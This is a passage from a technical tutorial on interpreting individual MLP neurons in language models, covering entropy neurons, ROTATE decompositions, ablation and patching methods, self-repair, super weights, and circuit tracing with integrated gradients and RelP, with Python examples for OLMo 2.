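The second cosine of neuron 29.10900 is just short of −0.5. With a slightly lower threshold, the neuron would count as an ordinary depletion neuron. Researchers comparing neurons should therefore report the cosines as well as the class.

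These examples are also unusually clear. For most classes, Gerstner and Schütze picked the neuron with the highest kurtosis among the prediction and suppression neurons, and all the neurons they picked are in the last few layers. They acknowledge that this selection could be seen as cherry-picking and that their readings may not apply to polysemantic neurons or earlier layers.

### Double checking

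In most neurons, w_gate and w_in are almost perpendicular, but both vectors can still detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Suppose w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1), and the concept lies in the direction (1, 1). The two vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the concept.

Having two different reading vectors makes the neuron more selective. If both were (1, 0), the activation would be positive wherever the stream's first coordinate is positive, which is half of the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates have to be positive, which leaves a quarter of the plane. Both designs also produce small positive activations when both readings are negative. At the point (2, −3), the first design gives an activation of 3.52, while the second gives −5.28, so the neuron would push the stream away from whatever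 it normally promotes.

In neuron 29.4180, w_gate and w_in have a cosine of −0.03, but "here" is the top token in both projections. Both vectors seem to detect a place word that "there" could follow. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two vectors have unrelated meanings.

### What the model's real inputs change

A neuron's weights show how it would respond to any given residual stream vector, but not which vectors occur in practice. This is why the weights of neuron 31.9634 suggested the wrong sign combination as its usual one.

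A large weight between two components may be partly a side effect of superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that a polysemantic neuron's contribution depends on context, so two neurons that appear strongly connected from their weights may seldom affect each other on real text.

A reading from weights is therefore best treated as a prediction about the neuron's activations, which still needs a test on text.

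### Entropy neurons

Some neurons, called entropy neurons, have an unusually long w_out that changes all the token scores by nearly the same amount. Training penalises large weights, so the length suggests that these neurons do something useful, even though the near-uniform change makes them look useless in a vocabulary projection. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so it is low when the model is confident.

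In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used singular value decomposition to work out how entropy neurons affect the model's output. This method splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions and gives each a strength. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the unembedding matrix's 768 directions have almost no strength, so input along them barely affects the matrix's output. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions.

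Entropy neurons still increase the length of the residual stream vector. The final normalisation step then divides the vector by a larger number, which shrinks its other components and all the token scores. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the vector's length, the scores fall to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

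Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring how the model's loss changed, then repeating the test with the size used in the normalisation step held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction.

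*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides even more direct evidence. Replacing the activations of the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages lowered the entropy by over 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without normalisation, the same intervention changed neither entropy nor loss.

These neurons can reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues describe a web text with the misspelling "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", GPT-2 small confidently predicts "otherapy", but an entropy neuron lowers its confidence and therefore the penalty. The same neuron is active when text repeats itself. Holding its activation down to its earlier average during a repeated passage reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%.

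A researcher can find entropy neurons from weights alone by calculating what fraction of each w_out's length lies in the weakly read directions. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in several models, including LLaMA2 7B, for which they used the 40 weakest of 4,096 directions. Gerstner and Schütze also used 40 directions for OLMo-7B-0424 and found only two entropy neurons.

The mechanism probably can't work exactly the same way in OLMo 2, which rescales the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. A neuron therefore can't lengthen the stream just by writing a larger vector. It can only change how much of the block's output, whose size is roughly fixed, lies in the weakly read directions.

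Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. These neurons would also be easy to miss in a list of top tokens because they affect the whole vocabulary. Finding them requires token counts from the training text, which are available for OLMo but not for Llama.

### ROTATE: splitting a neuron into several directions

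A polysemantic neuron's projection mixes several themes, and sometimes none of them is visible in the top tokens. ROTATE, which Avrahamy and colleagues introduced in April 2026, splits a weight vector w into up to 50 directions, called vocabulary channels, each with a clearer theme. The search for these channels uses only the weights.

For each channel, the program looks for a vector v that has a high kurtosis but stays close to w. It does this by minimising

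L = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term decreases as the kurtosis rises. The remaining terms increase as v turns away from w, which stops the program from choosing a clear theme unrelated to the neuron. The number λ balances the two aims.

The program doesn't adjust v directly. It adjusts another vector, h, and obtains v from w by a Householder reflection:

v = w − 2 × (w·h) / (h·h) × h

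This mirrors w across the plane perpendicular to h, so its length stays the same. For example, if w is (1, 0) and h is (1, −1), v is (0, 1). The program starts with a random h and improves it by gradient descent for up to 3,000 steps. Two reflections in a row would make a true rotation, but Avrahamy and colleagues found that one works just as well.

Starting again from another random h would usually lead back to the same theme. After each round, the program therefore masks the tokens that stood out most, setting their values to zero in later rounds, so the next search has to find a high kurtosis among the remaining tokens. In a test with 20 rounds per neuron, the channels together accounted for 78% of the weight vector's length with masking and 19% without it. The main experiments used 50 rounds per vector.

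Neuron 496 in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an example of a readable result. Its w_gate has channels for instructions and acceptance, and its w_in has channels for instructions, loyalty and control. The channels of w_out include "follow", "orders" and "obedience". The neuron appears to connect being told to do something with doing it.

#### How well the channels predict activations

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of w_gate for 100 random neurons in each of two Llama layers. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. They call the resulting score faithfulness. For comparison, they used the SAE features closest in direction to w_gate, with descriptions from two sources.

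A second test measured completeness by giving a judge model five descriptions and a text that activated the neuron. One description belonged to the channel that best matched the text, and the remaining four came from other neurons.

| Method | Faithfulness, layer 18 | Faithfulness, layer 22 | Completeness, layer 18 | Completeness, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
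| SAE features, Neuronpedia descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| SAE features, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did clearly better than the SAE features, but 29% to 42% of its channels failed the first test. The random baseline for faithfulness is also well above the 5% false-pass rate the significance test should allow, so part of every method's score may come from general differences between the two sets of sentences.

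ROTATE finds its channels without text, but the language model that wrote the channel descriptions received examples of text that activated the neuron as well as each channel's top 50 tokens. The scores therefore don't show how well someone could predict a neuron's activations from the weights alone.

In Gemma-2-2B, Avrahamy and colleagues measured where a channel's top tokens rank in the ordinary projection of the same vector. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, barely better than the 128,000 expected for random tokens. ROTATE therefore finds themes that the ordinary list doesn't show, so the list can't be used to confirm them. Splitting that list into groups of 50 tokens gave a faithfulness of only 0.10, compared with 0.46 to 0.47 for ROTATE on the same layers.

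They also removed single channels from w_gate. The neuron's activation fell to almost zero on texts that matched the removed channel and stayed nearly the same on other texts. Some of this drop is expected from the test's design, because each text is matched to the channel closest in direction to the stream. But the small effect on other texts suggests that the channels are separate.

#### Better descriptions of whole neurons

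Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each whole neuron by combining the descriptions of 25 channels from w_gate and 25 from w_in. They made separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. A judge model then compared these with competing descriptions of 150 random Llama neurons and chose the one that better explained a given activation. It chose ROTATE's descriptions about two to three times as often as the competing ones.

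ROTATE's descriptions had their largest advantage over Transluce's on moderately strong activations, those ranked 100th to 500th in the sample, where they won 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, ROTATE was nearly tied with descriptions that combined top examples and ordinary vocabulary projections. This is expected, since descriptions based on top examples should fit the strongest activations best. The comparison only covers what activates the neuron, so it doesn't show whether ROTATE also better describes the neuron's effect on the output.

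Avrahamy and colleagues report that splitting one weight vector for every neuron in a Llama-3.1-8B layer takes about 6.7 hours on an H100 GPU. They also report 11 minutes per round for 5,000 neurons, which implies a total of about 26 hours for the same layer. Timing a small batch first would help anyone planning to process a whole model.

### Early layers and attention heads

In Llama, ROTATE's faithfulness was about 0.50 in layers 4 and 8, and its completeness was 0.41 in layer 4 and 0.36 in layer 8. These scores are above the random baselines but lower than those in layer 18. Neurons in early layers may respond to properties that a list of next tokens can't express, such as the style of the surrounding text.

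*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes another approach, for the first layer of GPT-2 small. Six of that layer's attention heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text, so their combined output is close to a weighted sum of contributions from the individual words. Gibson used the weights, plus one ordinary text to set the scale, to calculate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise or lower a neuron's input if it appeared nearby. For neuron 704, the tokens that raise the input most include "favour", "BBC" and "Scotland", and those that lower it most include "color", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron seems to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found hundreds of such neurons this way, including some that didn't activate on the text used to set the scale.

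Applying this to Llama or OLMo would take extra work. The calculation relies on GPT-2's learned position vectors, and the gated neurons in those models have two inputs instead of one.

Researchers can also compare w_out with what later attention heads read. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their weights connect to the model's five induction heads, which help it continue a passage that has appeared before. Replacing the top 1,000 neurons' activations with their averages removed 19.5% of the model's advantage on repeated text, while doing the same to random sets of equal size typically removed 0.1%. The ranking therefore identified neurons that contribute to this advantage, but the effect was spread across many of them, with the top 100 accounting for less than 1%.

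## Testing a neuron's effect by changing its activation

Top examples and weights suggest what a neuron does, but they don't show whether the model relies on it for a particular answer. To test this, researchers replace the neuron's activation with another number while the model runs, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. The conclusion can depend on the number they choose.

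### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average activation over a set of other prompts, and resample ablation uses the activation from one other prompt, usually a random one. Patching uses the activation from a prompt that differs from the original in a chosen way. Scaling multiplies the activation, or adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

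Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 on "The capital of France is" and 2.4 on the same sentence about Sweden, with an average of 2.5 over many such sentences:

| Intervention | New activation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the answer depend on this neuron writing anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | 2.5 | Does it depend on how this prompt differs from a typical one? |
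| Resample ablation | 2.3, from a random prompt | Would another prompt's value do just as well? |
| Patching | 2.4, from the Swedish prompt | Does this neuron help tell France from Sweden? |
| Scaling | 5.2, twice the original | What happens if the neuron writes more? |

Zero is not a neutral value for every neuron. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Such a neuron might have an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The midpoint, 3, would favour neither answer. Setting the activation to 0 would move it further towards "false" than the false statement itself does, so the model may get worse at recognising true statements and better at recognising false ones.

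Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose, λ. With a for the activation on the prompt, a′ for the activation on its counterpart, m for their midpoint and v for the replacement value,

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the information, and a dose of −1 sets the activation to the counterpart's value. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one.

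In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared how much damage the methods do. They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons (coordinates inside the attention heads) in Mistral 7B. The model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, 50% with each neuron's average and 51% with its most common value. Activations taken from random characters, random tokens or generated text reduced accuracy to 18–27%, presumably because they add wrong information as well as removing the right information. Most of these neurons have activations centred near zero, so the choice between zero and the average may matter more for some MLP neurons.

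Scaling a neuron's activation can produce striking results that are weak evidence of its normal role. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of the model's 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model was described as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." Each push was 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream vector, far more than one neuron would normally write. About a third of the replies to strong pushes also changed when the only difference was the batch of prompts they were run in.

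### Measuring the effect

A logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Researchers often measure an intervention by the difference between two logits, called the margin. With c for the correct token and w for a chosen wrong one,

m = logit(c) − logit(w)

If "Paris" has a logit of 18 and "Stockholm" 14, the margin is 4. An intervention that changes them to 17 and 15 halves the margin. If the margin falls by more than 100%, the wrong token now has the higher logit. The margin can show changes that barely affect the probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a fall in the margin from 8 to 6 lowers the probability of the correct one only from 99.97% to 99.75%.

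This code compares zero ablation with patching for three neurons in OLMo 2 7B. It reuses `model` and `tok` from the recording example and changes the activations only at the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

```python
neurons = [500, 812, 4071]
down = model.model.layers[20].mlp.down_proj

def run(prompt, new=None):
    seen = {}
    def hook(module, inputs):
        act = inputs[0].clone()
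        seen["old"] = act[0, -1, neurons].clone()
        if new is not None:
            act[0, -1, neurons] = new.to(act)
        return (act,)
    handle = down.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)
    ids = tok(prompt, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**ids).logits[0, -1].float()
    handle.remove()
    return logits, seen["old"]

def margin(logits, right=" Paris", wrong=" Stockholm"):
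    r, w = [tok(t, add_special_tokens=False).input_ids[0]
            for t in (right, wrong)]
    return (logits[r] - logits[w]).item()

france = "The capital of France is"
clean, old = run(france)
_, swedish = run("The capital of Sweden is")
print("clean", margin(clean))
print("zero ", margin(run(france, torch.zeros_like(old))[0]))
print("patch", margin(run(france, swedish)[0]))
```

Researchers usually test only the most promising neurons this way. To find them, they first estimate every neuron's effect from the gradient of the margin with respect to its activation a, written ∂m/∂a:

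estimated drop in margin = (a − a_new) × ∂m/∂a

For zero ablation, a_new is 0, so the estimate is activation × gradient. A neuron with an activation of 2.5 and a gradient of 0.4 has an estimated effect of 1.0. Replacing its activation with 2.3 instead of 0 gives an estimated effect of 0.08.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly all the way to the activation's new value. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B's neurons, found that the estimate works well for choosing candidates but overestimates the effect of large changes. Normalisation and interactions between later components both make the margin change nonlinearly. Researchers who trace circuits, such as Arora and colleagues, can reduce these errors with refinements like integrated gradients and RelP.

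### Scar, Simba and an 18-neuron group

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B correctly answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When 18 neurons associated with the film are removed, the model answers "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves it at 0.91.

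The comparison with random neurons shows that removing just any 18 neurons doesn't produce the effect. But the demonstration doesn't establish whether all 18 are necessary, whether other neurons could have the same effect, or whether the group matters for other questions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated these issues with groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, testing all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group, including the empty one. The experiments didn't include Goodfire's 18 neurons, which have 262,144 subsets.

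### Twelve neurons with a constant signal

In the first of two studies, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz estimated the effect of zeroing each neuron in layers 14 and 21, then measured it for all of them. For each question, the group consisted of the six neurons with the strongest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Zeroing the group cut the margin by 27%, and zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers did nothing. Other replacement values gave a very different picture:

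| Intervention on the 12 neurons | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |

The neurons' activations hardly changed from one question to another. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about Paris or which letter is correct. A researcher who used only zero ablation and a comparison with random neurons could easily have called these neurons "capital-city neurons".

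Several other checks would have supported that mistake. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. The results held for rephrased questions, and neurons chosen on the original ten questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. Neurons that do the same thing on every question would be expected to transfer to new questions, so the transfer doesn't support the finding here as it usually would.

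### Patching the intermediate step

Yavuz's second study used questions that require two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", a model has to identify Simba and then recall that Scar killed his father. Simba is the intermediate entity, or bridge. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each model, kept the 10 or 11 that it answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. All three models recalled almost all the separate facts but could combine them in only about half of the questions. When they failed, they often gave the bridge as the answer.

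For each remaining question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" or its equivalent. The models then usually began their answer with the bridge. For example, they answered "France" instead of "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
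|---|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answer flips with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer (median) | 4 neurons | 2 neurons | 2 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two separate subsets each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

These groups were much more specific to their questions. Patching them cut the margin by a median of 152% to 189%, depending on the model, but patching the same neurons for a different two-step question cut it by only 9% to 18%. Besides lowering the correct answer's logit by a median of 3.7, patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1.

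However, part of the effect comes from damage. When Yavuz took the replacement values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%, roughly half the drop from the matching values. The group therefore can't be described simply as the place where the model stores "Simba".

Flipping an answer rarely required patching the full group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. For some other questions, one neuron was enough. The effect grew gradually as more neurons were patched. A subset's effect was usually about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

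Separate subsets that could each flip the answer were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, but a simple example shows why the pattern is plausible. If each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, any five can overcome a margin of 2.2, so the group contains two separate sets that can each flip the answer. A margin of 4.2 requires nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Whether a group looks indispensable therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

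These are small experiments on small models, with only one random group per question. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets by their margins and didn't check what the model wrote with those subsets patched. Because the candidates were neurons with strong individual effects, the method could miss neurons that matter only in combination.

### When later layers compensate

Changing an activation also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers sometimes offset part of the effect. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how disabling one attention layer made another contribute more to the answer.

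Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a model compensate when an attention head's output is replaced. They compared the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit after the replacement. If a head directly adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

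Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a component often shortens the residual stream, so this step enlarges all the remaining contributions, the opposite of what happens with entropy neurons. If the correct token's logit is 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3, enough to hide the removal of a component that contributed 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation is especially likely to shorten the stream. For one head in a small model, it did so on all the tokens they examined, compared with 91% of tokens for resampling.

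OLMo 2 adds another source of compensation because it also normalises each MLP block's output. Suppose a block's output is (3, 4) and one neuron contributes (3, 0). Before the learned gains are applied, normalisation changes the second coordinate from 4 to 1.13. Without the neuron, the output is (0, 4) and the second coordinate becomes 1.41. Removing the neuron therefore increases the other neurons' contribution by 25% before any later layer runs.

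MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed component by suppressing less. Suppose an early component raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, though, the neurons involved differed a lot between prompts.

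Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons oppose the signal all the time, rather than switching on in response to damage. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neuron 11065 in layer 18 accounts for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict on true and false statements. When they changed its activation in steps, the contributions of some later neurons changed in proportion. Across four models, 68 of the 81 later units they tested followed this pattern, including 52 that opposed the signal. They chose units connected to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for neurons in general. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar case in GPT-2 XL, where certain attention heads normally lower the margin by 0.41. Removing ten of the heads that retrieve the answer reduced this suppression by 0.32.

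A small effect doesn't show that a neuron is unimportant, because the model may compensate or other neurons may contribute the same information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding backups by disabling the main components and then retesting the others. Components that had little effect in the intact model may be essential once the main ones are disabled.

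### Super weights

Changing a single weight in some models does more damage than changing thousands of others. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average benchmark score fell from 70% to 35%, and it could no longer write sensible text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, reduced the score by less than one percentage point.

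Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on OLMo and a newer Llama model. The table's Llama-7B row comes from Yu and colleagues. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy score |
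|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 5.67 → 1,211 | 75% → 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 81% → 25% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 61% → 27% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73% → 61% |

The Llama-7B weight is one of the 4,096 numbers in the w_out of neuron 7003 in layer 2. The neuron's activation is already large, and the weight multiplies it into an enormous value in coordinate 3968 of the residual stream, which persists through all later layers. Restoring this value after removing the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the value explains only part of the damage. Removing the weight also makes common function words much more probable. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B normally gives "cold" a probability of 81%, but without the weight the most probable next word is "the", at 9%.

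Zeroing neuron 7003 removes its entire w_out, including the super weight, so it should do about as much harm as removing the super weight alone. A study that ranked neurons by how much zeroing them hurt French grammar could therefore put this neuron first, although it matters just as much for English or arithmetic. Yu and colleagues list other such neurons, including 1710 and 8041 in layer 1 of OLMo-1B, and 7467 in layer 1 and 8275 in layer 2 of OLMo-7B. Both lists are for the July 2024 versions of the models.

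Mean ablation can also be unsuitable for these neurons. Their enormous values occur at a fixed position in the text, so an average over all positions would be far too low at that position and too high everywhere else. Researchers can calculate a separate average for each position or, like Yavuz, intervene only at the last token.

It is less clear which newer models have super weights. Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Llama 3.2 models, with no measurable effect. But size is a poor way to identify super weights, since Llama-7B's isn't its largest weight. Yu and colleagues instead look for layers where both the input and the output of `down_proj` contain an extreme value, which takes a single run of the model. Anyone planning to zero neurons in a model that the published lists don't cover can run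 this check first.

Severe damage also doesn't show that only this weight could serve its function. In *Superweight Surgery*, a small trained patch recovered about 93% of the performance that OLMo-1B lost when its super weight was removed. The patch spread its changes over many other weights rather than recreating the missing one.

### Controls for a sound test

Random neurons are a necessary control, but the neurons being tested can easily show a larger effect. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on every run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons in a random group will probably be weakly active, so zeroing them should change little. A fairer comparison uses several groups of random neurons from the same layers as the tested neurons, with activations of similar size.

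The other checks address problems that random neurons can't reveal:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Use averages and values from similar prompts as well as zeros | A constant signal with no information about the question |
| Patch from an unrelated prompt | Damage that doesn't depend on the intended content |
| Measure the loss on ordinary text | A neuron that the whole model depends on |
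| Test smaller subsets and report the original margin | Unnecessary neurons and alternative groups |
| Use rephrased and different questions that played no part in choosing the neurons | An effect tied to one wording, or one that is the same for every question |
| Disable the group, then test other components again | Backups that hide a neuron's importance |
| Repeat the test with the final normalisation held fixed | Effects of a change in the stream's length |
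| Let the model write its answer | A change in margin that doesn't change the answer |
| Repeat some runs with a different batch size | Differences caused by rounding |

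## Tracing the neurons behind a single answer

To run an ablation test, a researcher needs to know which neurons to change. Circuit tracing finds them by working backwards from one of the model's answers to the neurons that contributed to it and the connections between them. Most earlier work traced circuits through whole blocks or learned units such as SAE features, because researchers expected neuron circuits to be too large to study. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits in Llama-3.1-8B can be about as small as SAE circuits if the researcher picks the right coordinates and scores them well.

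### From an answer to a circuit

The researcher first chooses a number to represent the answer. When the model has to choose between two words, such as "is" and "are", the number is the difference between their logits. For open-ended questions, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits.

A program then scores every neuron at every token position, since a neuron may matter at one token and not at another. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so a six-token prompt produces about 2.75 million candidates. The highest-scoring ones form the circuit.

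To test the circuit, the researcher sets all the other neurons to their average activations over a dataset and checks whether the model still prefers the right answer. Two measures summarise the result:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Each m is the chosen number, averaged over the test examples. For m_full, the model runs normally, and for m_none, every neuron is set to its average activation. For m_circuit, only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations, and for m_rest, only the neurons outside the circuit do. Suppose the chosen number is the margin, and m_full is 4, m_none is 0.5, m_circuit is 3.8 and m_rest is 0.6. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.94, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.03.

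A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. High completeness means that neurons outside the circuit can still produce the answer. This can happen when separate groups of neurons are each sufficient to produce it.

This test uses the original model, so poor scoring can make a circuit larger than necessary but can't make a bad circuit look good. The attention heads stay active during the test, though, so a faithful circuit of 200 neurons doesn't mean that those neurons could produce the answer by themselves.

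### Integrated gradients

The plain gradient estimate, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient, can be badly wrong when the neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the margin rises by 1 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. At an activation of 4 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of zeroing the neuron is also 0, but zeroing it would lower the margin by 2.

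Integrated gradients avoids this mistake by averaging the gradient along the way:

score = (a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂a at n points between a′ and a

Here a is the neuron's activation on the prompt and a′ is its activation on a counterpart prompt, or zero if there is no counterpart. In the example, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, so its average is 0.5, and 4 × 0.5 gives the correct effect of 2.

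Each point requires another backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten. The method can still be imprecise, because a few points may miss where the gradient changes.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's ordinary computation unchanged but simplifies the gradient by treating some intermediate numbers as constants:

| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
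|---|---|
| RMSNorm | The number it divides by stays fixed |
| Swish(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | σ(z) stays fixed |
| Attention | The strength with which each token attends to the others stays fixed |
| Swish(x_gate) × x_in | The gradient is halved |

The score is then (a − a′) multiplied by this simplified gradient.

The halving prevents double counting. For example, a gated neuron with x_gate = 2 and x_in = 3 has an activation of 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28, with σ(2) held fixed at 0.88. The gradient is 2.64 for x_gate and 1.76 for x_in. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 5.28 both times, for a total of 10.56, twice the actual activation. Halving the gradients makes the two contributions add up to 5.28. Without the halving, a path through three gated MLP blocks would receive eight times too much credit.

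In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the method with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with the right name. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for the plain gradient estimate. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

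RelP isn't always better than simpler methods. In a benchmark that traces whole attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and one version of the plain gradient estimate. RelP and integrated gradients can also select almost the same neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applied both methods to Pythia-1B, an older open model, and 44 of the top 50 neurons were the same. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 in both rankings.

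Because RelP holds these numbers fixed, it also misses some of the effects neurons have. Entropy neurons work by changing the final normalisation, and RelP counts almost none of that effect. It also does not count a neuron's effect in directing an attention head towards a particular word.

The following code scores every neuron in OLMo 2 7B for its contribution to ranking "Paris" above "Stockholm", with zero as the comparison value. It reuses `model` and `tok` from the recording example and assumes the model is on one GPU.

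```python
import types

acts = []

def norm_forward(self, x):
    h = x.float()
    size = (h.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True)
            + self.variance_epsilon).sqrt()
    return (self.weight * h / size.detach()).to(x.dtype)

def mlp_forward(self, x):
    gate, up = self.gate_proj(x), self.up_proj(x)
    a = gate * torch.sigmoid(gate).detach() * up
    a = (a + a.detach()) / 2                 # halves the gradient
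    acts.append(a)
    return self.down_proj(a)

for part in model.modules():
    name = type(part).__name__
    if name.endswith("RMSNorm"):
        part.forward = types.MethodType(norm_forward, part)
    if name.endswith("MLP"):
        part.forward = types.MethodType(mlp_forward, part)
for layer in model.model.layers:             # fixes attention
    for proj in (layer.self_attn.q_proj, layer.self_attn.k_proj):
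        proj.register_forward_hook(lambda m, i, out: out.detach())

model.requires_grad_(False)
ids = tok("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt").input_ids
emb = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids.to(model.device))
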